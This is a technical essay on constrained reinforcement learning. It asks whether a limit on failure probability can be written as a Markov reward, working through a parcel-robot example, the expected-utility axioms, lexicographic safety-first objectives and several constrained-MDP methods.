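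Constraints cannot express everything either. Suppose the site manager bans randomising, so that always taking the medium route or always taking the slow route is acceptable, but tossing a coin between them is not. The coin toss's visit counts are the average of the two routes' counts, so any set of constraints that allows both routes also allows the coin toss.

### A ranking of all policies

The third sense is the most demanding. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two rewards that rank all policies the same way also have the same optimal policies, but rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the remaining policies differently.

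Skalse and Abate prefer this sense because learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment. A robot in training has to choose between imperfect policies, like the two that take the medium route in 80% of runs, and the reward should steer it to the better one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) also list reliable comparison of suboptimal policies as an advantage of deriving rewards from expected utility theory.

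Skalse and Abate's main theorem concerns tasks that rank policies by their values on several rewards. If a single reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can some weighted sum of the original rewards. The proof relies on values being linear in visit counts. The single reward's value can depend only on the original rewards' values, and a linear function that depends only on other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The theorem assumes that all the rewards share one discount factor, but the same reasoning covers an undiscounted task reward and failure probability if every run ends.

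They then apply it to maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another. To get a full ranking, they have to fill the gap that an engineer's limit leaves open, namely how to compare two policies that both break it. In terms of failure probability, their ranking works like this:

- A policy that meets the limit beats one that breaks it.
- Between two policies that meet it, the one with the higher task reward wins.
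- Between two policies that break it, the one that fails less often wins.

Only the task reward counts on one side of the threshold and only the failure probability on the other, so this is not a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate conclude that no single reward reproduces the ranking unless the two rewards already rank all policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or the threshold is at least as high as the best value any policy can reach.

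The last exception is correct when no policy reaches the threshold, but not always when the best policies reach it exactly. Suppose the parcel robot's limit is zero and there is a second slow route, which also never fails but has a task reward of 5 instead of 6. The first slow route should rank above the second. Two policies that take the fast route in 1% of runs and different slow routes in the rest should tie, because both break the limit by failing in 0.1% of runs. But any reward that ties these policies must give the two slow routes the same value, so it can't rank the first above the second.

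For "never fail", the answer depends on what it means to encode the task. A large enough penalty for failure makes the best safe policy optimal, but no reward ranks all policies by safety first and task performance second. Skalse and Abate's result on strict priorities between rewards also implies that no reward can produce this ranking.

### Is a full ranking too much to ask?

One objection to requiring a full ranking of policies is that it includes many comparisons nobody cares about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how strict the requirement is. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Over the set of all randomised policies, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

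Even the parcel robot's rewards with penalties of 40 and 41 form a hackable pair. At a penalty of 40, the fast route scores 6, and a policy that takes the slow route in 99% of runs and the medium route in 1% scores 5.994. At 41, the fast route scores 5.9 and the mixed policy about 5.994, so the order reverses. It would be odd to say that one of these rewards expresses a task and the other fails completely.

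The constraints are weaker for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that each reward then has a non-constant alternative that changes the ranking only by adding or removing ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If only the three deterministic routes are compared, a reward of 2 for medium, 1 for slow and 0 for fast gives exactly the order that the specification requires.

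However, the objection doesn't rescue the probability limit when the robot may randomise. Keep only the comparisons that the engineer asked for: policies within the limit beat policies beyond it, and task reward ranks those within it. Taking the medium route in half the runs and the slow route in the other half gives a task reward of 6.5. So does taking the fast route in one run out of eight and the slow route otherwise. Both policies meet the limit, so they must tie. In terms of the routes' values under the new reward,

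$$\tfrac12 v_M + \tfrac12 v_S = \tfrac18 v_F + \tfrac78 v_S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_M = \tfrac14 v_F + \tfrac34 v_S.$$

The medium route must also rank above the slow one. Since $v_M$ lies between $v_S$ and $v_F$, the fast route then ranks above both, although it breaks the limit. So a reward that ranks the permitted policies correctly is the task reward on another scale. A reward could still get the order nearly right, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent might lose under the best approximation.

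### Changing the objective instead of the reward

Economists usually model caution by applying a concave function to the outcome, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of the reward prefers the certain 5, which scores 2.24 against the gamble's 1.66.

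In general, a designer can't build this caution into a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. With such a discount factor, a sequence that switches between two state-action pairs can split the total discount weight between them in any proportion, so one return can't be a curved function of the other. The theorem requires the rankings to match even on sequences that the environment may make impossible. If the environment branches like a tree and each run is rewarded only at the end, the designer can apply any transformation to the return, but must know the environment in detail. Skalse and Abate find a similar obstacle for tasks about what the agent could do, such as always being able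 to get back to the start.

A concave function of the return still would not produce a probability limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani and colleagues, shows why in a comparison of 17 ways to write down objectives, covering all 289 ordered pairs. It distinguishes between applying a function $f$ to each run's return and applying it to the average:

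$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(G)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\bigr).$$

Applying $f$ to the average return can express a threshold on a probability. If a run returns −1 for failure and 0 for success, $f$ can be 1 when the average is at least −0.05, meaning the robot fails at most 5% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Scoring each run and then averaging the scores cannot express this threshold, even if the scores depend on the run's full history. If successful runs score higher than failed ones, more successes always raise the average, even when the robot is already within the limit.

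Subramani and colleagues found no practical formalism that covers all the others. Five of them can each express a ranking that the other four can't:

- **Outer nonlinear rewards** apply a function to the expected return, as above.
- **Reward machines** switch between reward functions as the run unfolds.
- **Linear temporal logic** scores a policy by the probability that a run satisfies a formula.
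- **Limit average rewards** use the long-run average instead of a discounted sum.
- **Regularised reinforcement learning** adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over the actions.

One of their examples resembles a robot that stands at the edge of a pit and falls in with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The robot never falls if $\alpha$ is zero, but is certain to fall eventually if $\alpha$ is at all above zero. A temporal-logic formula or a long-run average can rank $\alpha = 0$ above all other values, and rank those equally. Discounted rewards and reward machines can't, because the values they assign change smoothly with $\alpha$.

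Subramani and colleagues compare only stationary policies, and they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. Maximising a task reward under one limit on failure is an easy special case, because a linear program can solve it when the environment is known. They also doubt that going beyond scores for whole runs gains much. When only finitely many runs are possible, a ranking of probability distributions over runs violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice if such scores cannot express it.

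## Which rule of rational preference does a probability limit break?

A limit on the probability of failure breaks two of the standard axioms of rational choice, independence and continuity. Any agent that maximises an expected reward obeys both, so no reward can rank policies the way the limit does. Some critics conclude that hard limits are irrational, while others conclude that the axioms are too strong for safety.

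### Four axioms about lotteries

The axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s book on game theory. They concern preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every policy of the parcel robot is a lottery whose outcomes are runs.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
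- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference. Completeness allows someone to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but it is violated if they have no way of comparing justice with mercy.

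Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence with the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. Someone who prefers A to B must pick one of them before seeing the coin. They get their pick if the coin landed tails, and C if it landed heads. Their pick matters only if the coin landed tails, so it seems reasonable to pick A.

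Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If no number of delivered parcels could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing someone, the preference is not continuous.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The scale and zero point of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

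### The fifth axiom

If the outcomes are whole runs, the four axioms are already enough to define a reward. The designer can reward each step with the change in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is that history followed by step $t$. But this reward can depend on the entire history. A Markov reward needs a further axiom, which researchers found in stages.

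Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that rewards with a fixed discount factor cannot represent some preferences. In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns values to seven plans, such as 50 for staying on the high path and 0 for staying on the middle one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that reproduce five of the values get the other two wrong and in the wrong order. The order is also wrong for any other fixed discount factor below 1. Pitis then added three axioms to the usual four and derived a formula in which the value of a plan is an immediate reward plus a multiple of the value of what follows. The multiple can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

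Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached the same formula with a single extra axiom, memorylessness, which requires that past steps not affect how the agent compares possible futures. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, so the value of a run is the sum of its rewards. If the robot prefers road X to road Y in the morning and road Z to road W in the afternoon, additivity requires it to prefer a day with X and Z to a day with Y and W, but memorylessness alone does not.

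The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, covers both cases. Write $t \cdot A$ for step $t$ followed by lottery $A$, and $\sim$ for indifference. For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

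In terms of utilities, this is easier to read:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

Putting a step in front of two lotteries therefore multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Suppose the robot has an even chance of a long or a short delivery, and must stop to recharge before only one of them. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the axiom requires the robot to be indifferent to which delivery has the stop.

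Their main theorem, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ for each step such that expected utility represents the preference and

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The preference itself determines the discounts. If they are all 1, the rewards simply add up. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward and the discounts from the preference.

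To move from comparing runs to comparing policies, they assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its distribution over histories is always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes this as a natural choice but only one of several. The choice doesn't affect the example of the three routes, because each run there lasts one step.

### Both violations on the three routes

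The slow route earns 6 and never fails. The fast route earns 10 and fails in 10% of runs. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 8 on average and fails in 5% of runs. Under the 5% limit, the coin toss beats the slow route and the slow route beats the fast one.

We can test independence by mixing each route half and half with the slow route. The slow route mixed with itself is unchanged, and the fast route mixed with the slow one is the coin toss. Since the slow route ranks above the fast one, independence requires it to rank above the coin toss too. But under the limit it ranks below, because the slow route scores 6 and the coin toss scores 8.

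In the covered-coin argument, what the robot may do on heads depends on what it would have done on tails. On tails, it takes the slow route in any case. If heads were the whole problem, the limit would require the slow route there too. But with the coin flip included, the robot can take the fast route on heads, because the safe runs on tails bring the average risk down to 5%, which the limit allows.

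To test continuity, look for a mixture of the best option, the coin toss, and the worst, the fast route, that is exactly as good as the slow route. If the share of the fast route is $\epsilon$, the failure probability is

$$0.05\,(1-\epsilon) + 0.10\,\epsilon = 0.05 + 0.05\,\epsilon.$$

For any $\epsilon$ above zero, the mixture breaks the limit and is worse than the slow route. At $\epsilon = 0$, the mixture is just the coin toss, which is better than the slow route, so no mixture is exactly as good as the slow route.

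Bowling and colleagues show the same two violations for a limit on an average. In their example, an agent chooses left or right twice, which gives four histories, and must maximise one signal while keeping the average of another at or above zero.

| History | Signal to maximise | Signal to keep at or above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR is feasible, averaging 0.5 on the main signal and 0 on the constrained signal, while LL is infeasible, so the mixture is preferred to LL. But when each is mixed half and half with RR, both are feasible, and the one containing LL is preferred because its main signal is higher, 0.5 against 0.25. This reversal violates independence. The paper's printed example for continuity wrongly relies on RR being infeasible, although the table gives RR a 1 on the constrained signal. The example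 works with LL as the infeasible option. The even mixture of RL and RR is preferred to the even mixture of LR and RR, which is preferred to LL, but adding any amount of LL to the best of the three makes it infeasible.

The violation of independence is harder to remove than the violation of continuity. Suppose the site manager deducts 10 points for each percentage point of risk above 5%, instead of ruling out policies that exceed the limit. The coin toss still scores 8 and the slow route 6, while the fast route scores $10 - 50 = -40$. Continuity now holds in this example, because a mixture of 23 parts coin toss to one part fast route scores exactly 6. But the slow route still scores higher than the fast one and lower than the coin toss, so independence still fails.

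A probability limit satisfies the fifth axiom if neither the task reward nor the failures are discounted, because moving a harmless step from one lottery to an equally likely one changes neither the average reward nor the failure probability. If only the task reward is discounted, as in the earlier shortcut example, the limit breaks this axiom too. According to Bowling and colleagues, the task of using each action in exactly one state also breaks it.

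### Are hard limits irrational?

An agent that violates independence can defeat its own plans. Suppose the parcel robot reapplies the 5% limit whenever it learns something new. It first chooses the coin toss, which is worth 8, over the medium route, which is worth 7. If the coin selects the fast route, the risk is now 10%, so that route is no longer permitted, and the best permitted option is to toss the coin again. The robot keeps tossing until the coin selects the slow route, so it always earns 6, less than the 7 it would have earned by committing to the medium route. It could also commit to obeying the coin, but then it would have to take the fast route whenever the coin selects it, even though it would reject that route if it reconsidered.

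A related objection from operations research is that a probability limit can make free information harmful. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example with a chance constraint in which learning more before deciding has negative value, and perfect information is even worse than partial information.

The three routes can produce the same pattern. Suppose the robot is not allowed to randomise, so its best choice is the medium route, which earns 7 and fails in 4% of runs. Now suppose a free inspection reveals, before each run, whether the robot would fail on that route. In 96% of runs it would not, so it takes the medium route and earns 7. In the other 4%, failure on the medium route is certain, so the robot has to take the slow route and earns 6. Its average falls to 6.96.

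A less precise warning lowers the robot's average reward by less. Suppose an alarm sounds in 1% of runs, and the medium route's risk is 50% when it sounds and about 3.5% when it doesn't. The robot takes the slow route only when it hears the alarm, and earns 6.99 on average. So by the robot's own standard, the alarm is worth −0.01, and a perfect inspection of the medium route is worth −0.04. A perfect inspection of the fast route would be valuable, however, because the robot could take that route in 90% of runs and the medium route in the rest, for an average of 9.7.

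The inspection of the medium route looks harmful because, under the limit, preventing failures has no value once the risk is below 5%. The inspection prevents four failures in every hundred runs but lowers task reward by 4 units. Suppose instead that each failure carried a fixed penalty, and that the inspection revealed nothing about the risk on the fast route. With a penalty of up to 30, the robot would take the fast route whatever the inspection found, so it would lose nothing. With a higher penalty, it would gain from the inspection.

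The site manager could also apply the limit to the average risk over all inspection results. The robot's best policy is then to take the medium route when the inspection clears it and the fast route otherwise, which earns 7.12 on average and fails in 0.4% of runs. Information can't hurt under this version of the limit, but whenever the inspection rules out the medium route, the robot takes a route known to have twice the permitted risk, and most site managers would presumably object to that.

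Preferences that violate expected utility theory do not always make information harmful. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, credits Peter Wakker with showing that such preferences can make information unwelcome, but studies one that never gives perfect information a negative value. It ranks policies by their worst expected benefit over a set of plausible probability distributions. The value is never negative because the decision-maker evaluates policies before the information arrives and may choose one that ignores it.

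Blau's example started a long argument. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* replied that Blau had only hinted at how the example supports wider objections to chance constraints. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting bad outcomes. It found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* later re-examined whether a problem with a chance constraint is equivalent to maximising some utility, and used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of such constraints.

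### Are the axioms too strong?

The axioms also have critics. Bowling and colleagues note that the independence axiom originally seemed implausible and made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. Pitis says the four classic axioms have long been debated and argues for only one of them, which forbids preferring each of two options to the other. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people's choices often violate expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is a separate question from whether they can state it rationally.

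In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, the computer scientist Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon treat constraints as a normal part of biological goals. An organism must keep its temperature, acidity and salt balance within limits to survive, and they argue that such drives are criteria to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. One example they give is the goal to "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". The best policy for an animal with this goal may be to forage half the time, and no reward can make that policy uniquely optimal.

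However, evidence that bodies have lethal limits doesn't show that animals have survival budgets. Dying of heat is a failure state, and an animal that traded the risk of death against food at a fixed rate would also take care not to overheat. The violation of independence comes from the budget on probability.

The practical case for limits is stronger. The axioms describe a single chooser who has settled every trade-off. An aviation regulator that sets a maximum failure rate doesn't know what each flight is worth, and may not want to let the airline decide how much weight to give a crash. A limit lets the regulator control the risk and leaves other decisions to the airline. Blau's example shows that a limit describes people's preferences poorly, since nobody is indifferent between a 1% and a 4% chance of a fall, but it is a weaker objection to a limit that one party imposes on another. A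 robot that follows such a limit literally can still behave inconsistently, so somebody has to decide when the limit applies and what the robot may know by then.

### Putting safety strictly first

A less drastic way to weaken the axioms is to drop continuity and keep independence. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that a preference satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence still has expected utilities, but each may be a list of numbers instead of a single one. The chooser compares these lists lexicographically, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries tie, and so on.

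Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's result to safety in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They add an axiom called Safety First, about an unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ that contain only safe outcomes, and every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\epsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\epsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even the smallest chance of the unsafe outcome makes the best safe lottery worse than the worst one. This violates continuity in the same way as the probability limit, with a sudden drop as soon as $\epsilon$ is above zero.

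If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, two numbers per outcome are enough to represent the preferences. A safe outcome has utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of failure. The chooser therefore picks the lottery with the lower failure probability, and compares expected ordinary utility only if the two probabilities are equal.

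For runs with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. If an event $e$ doesn't end the run and $\tau$ is the rest of the run, the utility is

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \bigl(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

The first entry carries the failure probability back from the end of the run without discounting it. In the second entry, $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so the reward for an event counts only in runs that end safely. A robot that delivers nine parcels and falls into a pit with the tenth gets no reward for the first nine. The task rewards for the three routes, by contrast, count whether or not the run fails. The result is a lexicographic MDP, in which rewards are lists that the agent compares in this way.

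In the paper's example, an agent has four steps to move around a small map, and leaving certain coloured states carries a 10% risk of disaster. From the green state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From the red state, left and right are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

Optimal policies are much simpler under these preferences than under limits. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does. With a limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. They attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and limits violate. Their theorem assumes that every entry is discounted, but the failure probability in the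 formula above isn't. The result still holds if the reward, which is the second entry, is discounted, because the agent can first discard all actions that raise its failure probability above the minimum and then maximise reward with the rest.

But safety first is a different specification from a 5% limit. The two rules rank the parcel robot's options differently, and a penalty of 60 for each failure gives a third ranking.

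| Rule | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit | Coin toss | Medium | Slow | Fast |
| Safety first | Slow | Medium | Coin toss | Fast |
| Penalty of 60 | Slow | Coin toss | Medium | Fast |

A longer list of rewards can't reproduce the limit either, because it drops only continuity, and the limit violates independence. If the slow route's list of expected utilities ranks above the fast route's, it also ranks above the average of the two, which is the coin toss's list. But the limit requires the coin toss to rank above the slow route.

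A probability limit resembles a lexicographic rule, because it first checks whether the policy meets the limit and then compares task rewards. The difference is that averaging scores for individual runs can't express the first check, as the previous section explained. Adding slack to a safety-first rule causes the same problem. A robot that accepts any policy within five percentage points of the lowest possible risk, and then maximises its task reward, chooses the coin toss and violates independence again.

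Without slack, the second entry may hardly ever matter, because two policies in a complicated environment rarely have exactly the same probability of failure, and a difference of one in a billion is enough to override any amount of task reward. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon. One use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as the results on large penalties for failure showed.

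## Can memory, a larger state or a changing reward remove the obstacle?

Memory alone can't remove the obstacle, because the parcel robot chooses its route before anything has happened that it could remember. A reward that changes over time can hold the long-run failure rate at 5%, but the rule that changes the reward then encodes the limit. A fixed reward can also achieve this rate if the designer redefines the robot's actions so that it chooses the probability of taking each route. In runs longer than one step, any repair must also deal with the fact that a limit that holds at the start may not hold later.

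### A limit that holds at the start but not at the fork

Suppose the robot reaches a fork with its usual three routes in half of all runs and follows a risk-free road in the other half. If it always takes the fast route at the fork, it fails in $0.5 \times 0.10 = 5\%$ of runs, which meets the limit. But its risk once it reaches the fork is 10%, so if it replans there under the same 5% limit, it chooses between the fast and slow routes with equal probability instead. Its average task reward at the fork drops from 10 to 8, and its overall risk drops to 2.5%, half the limit.

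This can't happen in an ordinary MDP. According to Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches. Many planning algorithms depend on this principle because they work backwards from the end of a run and never revise a later decision in light of an earlier one.

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska set out the example in full in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The agent goes to one of two places with equal probability. In one place, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. In the other, it can choose action $a$, which earns \$10 per step and leads to bad states 5% of the time, or action $b$, which earns \$20 per step and leads to bad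 states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

Measured from the start, action $a$ gives $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 12.5\%$ and action $b$ gives 15%, so the agent must plan to choose $a$. An agent that began at the choice would pick $b$, which earns twice the reward and is within the limit. Replanning therefore makes Haviv's agent break the original limit, whereas it makes the parcel robot too cautious. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) restates the example with failure probabilities instead of shares of time, and the same numbers produce the same reversal.

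Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. Suppose the agent reaches a state with probability $q$, and its risk in all other cases averages $p_{\text{other}}$. The limit that remains for that state is

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - (1-q)\,p_{\text{other}}}{q}.$$

In Haviv's example, the remaining limit is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.20)/0.5 = 0.05$, which only action $a$ meets. At the parcel robot's fork, it is $0.05/0.5 = 0.10$, which allows the fast route. They prove that, at each state the original plan reaches, the plan is optimal under the limit that remains there.

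They also explain why people may reject this solution. In another example, a person wants at most a 30% chance of going broke before retirement and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan for a winner is to squander the money, because winning is so rare that it hardly affects the overall chance of going broke. Likewise, if the robot reached the fork in only one run in 20 and the other runs carried no risk, it could fail at the fork every time and still meet its 5% limit.

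Haviv preferred to apply the limit to every run separately. No policy in his example could then satisfy it, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. For a failure probability, this remedy changes the specification, because a single run either fails or doesn't, so a 5% limit on each run means "never fail". Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decision affects, which in the example is the part after the choice. The agent then chooses $b$ from either starting point, but its overall figure is 15%.

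Misra and colleagues object that a safety guarantee shouldn't change with past outcomes. They give each state its own Lagrange multiplier and solve a game between the agent and the multipliers. Their solution to Haviv's example is also to choose $b$ from either starting point. By their own figures, this gives a 15% probability of failure from the start, above the 12.5% limit. For the starting state, they compare only the unavoidable branch's contribution, 10%, with the limit. They check the risk at the choice separately against the full 12.5%, so the total risk from the start can exceed the limit.

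### The same limit in every state

Lee and colleagues require the same fixed limit in every state. The agent should take the best-performing safe action, or the least unsafe action if none is safe. They also rule out randomising, so that people can explain what the agent does. At the fork, the parcel robot would take the medium route, giving an overall risk of 2%.

Even with this requirement, the agent can't choose its action in each state separately. In Haviv's example, the risk of action $b$ is within the limit in the state where the agent chooses it, but taking it pushes the risk from the starting state over the limit. An action's risk also depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which is why the agent in the earlier example kept switching between left and right.

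Lee and colleagues stop the switching by extending the planning horizon one step at a time. They begin with the probability that each action leads to failure in the very next step, which doesn't depend on any later choice, and exclude actions whose probability is above the limit. They then estimate the probability of failure within two steps, using the best policy among the remaining actions, exclude more actions, and repeat with a longer horizon. They never restore an excluded action, so with finitely many actions the exclusions must eventually stop. The agent then has an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, in which the task reward is enough.

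The method can be too cautious, excluding actions that would have been safe under the final policy. A follow-up, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023), defines an update rule and proves that it is stable. The rule meets only some of the paper's requirements and is even more cautious, so the paper relaxes it with "adaptive hysteresis", a heuristic that gives less cautious policies and remains stable on the paper's example. None of these methods writes the limit into the reward. They use the limit to determine which actions the agent may take, and the reward to choose among them.

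### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Szepesvári's statement that a constrained MDP can't be rewritten as an ordinary one was about an MDP with the same states and actions, but a designer can add states or actions.

For some limits, a larger state is enough. Suppose the robot may bump into things at most three times per run. Whether the next bump matters depends on how many there have been, so a reward that depends only on the robot's position can't express the rule. If the state includes the number of bumps so far, the fourth bump is an ordinary failure state, and the rule is "never fail". *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) similarly turns a problem in which a discounted loss must stay below a given value with probability 1 into a standard MDP. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes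 a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues that keeps the task reward while the agent is within its limit and gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds it.

A limit on probability is harder to handle this way. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent for exceeding its budget. It uses this method for limits on the average cost, the probability of exceeding the budget, and the average cost over the worst cases. Knowing the exact cost so far helps a learning algorithm work out which actions caused a violation. But if the robot may exceed three bumps in at most 5% of runs, the larger state just turns "more than three bumps" into a failure state that the robot may reach in at most 5% of runs. This is the original problem. The larger problem is still an MDP,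 and if it is finite, the argument about edges still applies.

Instead of past costs, the state can contain the failure probability that the robot is still allowed, $b$. With each action, the robot divides this allowance among the states that may come next, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s') \le b,$$

where entering a failure state takes an allowance of 1. Working backwards from the end of a run shows that a robot that keeps to this rule fails with probability at most $b$. In the example with the fork, it starts with 0.05 and assigns 0.10 to the fork and 0 to the safe road. If it replans at the fork, it finds an allowance of 0.10 and still takes the fast route. The same bookkeeping works for a coin toss, with 0.10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the robot no longer wants to toss again after seeing the result.

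With such a state, a fixed reward can encode the limit, provided that the robot's action is to announce the odds of each route and a random number generator then picks the route. For the three routes, let the reward for announcing the probabilities $x_F$, $x_M$ and $x_S$ be

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 10x_F + 7x_M + 6x_S & \text{if } 0.10x_F + 0.04x_M \le 0.05,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The only optimal action is to announce even odds of the fast and slow routes, which gives a reward of 8. Announcing the fast route for certain gives 0. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because the coin toss is now a single action with its own reward.

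This satisfies the wording of the reward hypothesis, but the reward depends on the robot's probability of failure instead of what happens in the run. To write this reward, the designer has to know the failure probability of every route. The allowance can also take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states, and the objection to limits that change along the way still applies. Misra and colleagues also object that related methods must work out which policies are still permitted at every step, which takes a lot of computation as the number of states, actions and constraints grows.

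### A penalty that follows the failure record

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues put the Lagrange multiplier in the state and let it change while the agent works. Their algorithm has two phases. During training, they hold the multipliers fixed at many different values and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for each. The reward is

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(r_i(s,a) - c_i\bigr),$$

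where $r_0$ is the task reward and the average of each signal $r_i$ must be at least $c_i$. During use, the multipliers start at zero. After every $T_0$ steps, each changes to

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda_i - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_t \bigl(r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_i\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the agent falls short of a requirement, the weight on that requirement rises, and the agent switches to the policy it learned for the new weight.

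The parcel robot can update its penalty after each delivery, adding $0.95\eta$ after a failure and subtracting $0.05\eta$ after a success. It takes the fast route while the penalty is below 40 and the slow route while it is above. With $\eta = 1$, it takes the fast route for about the first 800 deliveries and fails about 80 times, twice as often as the limit allows. The penalty then stays near 40, and the robot takes each route about half the time. After 10,000 deliveries it has failed about 540 times, or 5.4%. The excess of about 40 failures doesn't keep growing, so the failure rate approaches 5%.

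Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement, and that its expected task reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the furthest any signal can be from its requirement in one step. The theorem assumes that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin, that the average over each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average, and that the agent has learned the best policy for every multiplier. For the parcel robot, $B = 0.95$, so the bound on the loss is about 0.45 at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 10$, the early excess shrinks to about four failures, but the bound grows to 4.5. The guarantee applies only to long-run averages, not to any single delivery or to the first thousand.

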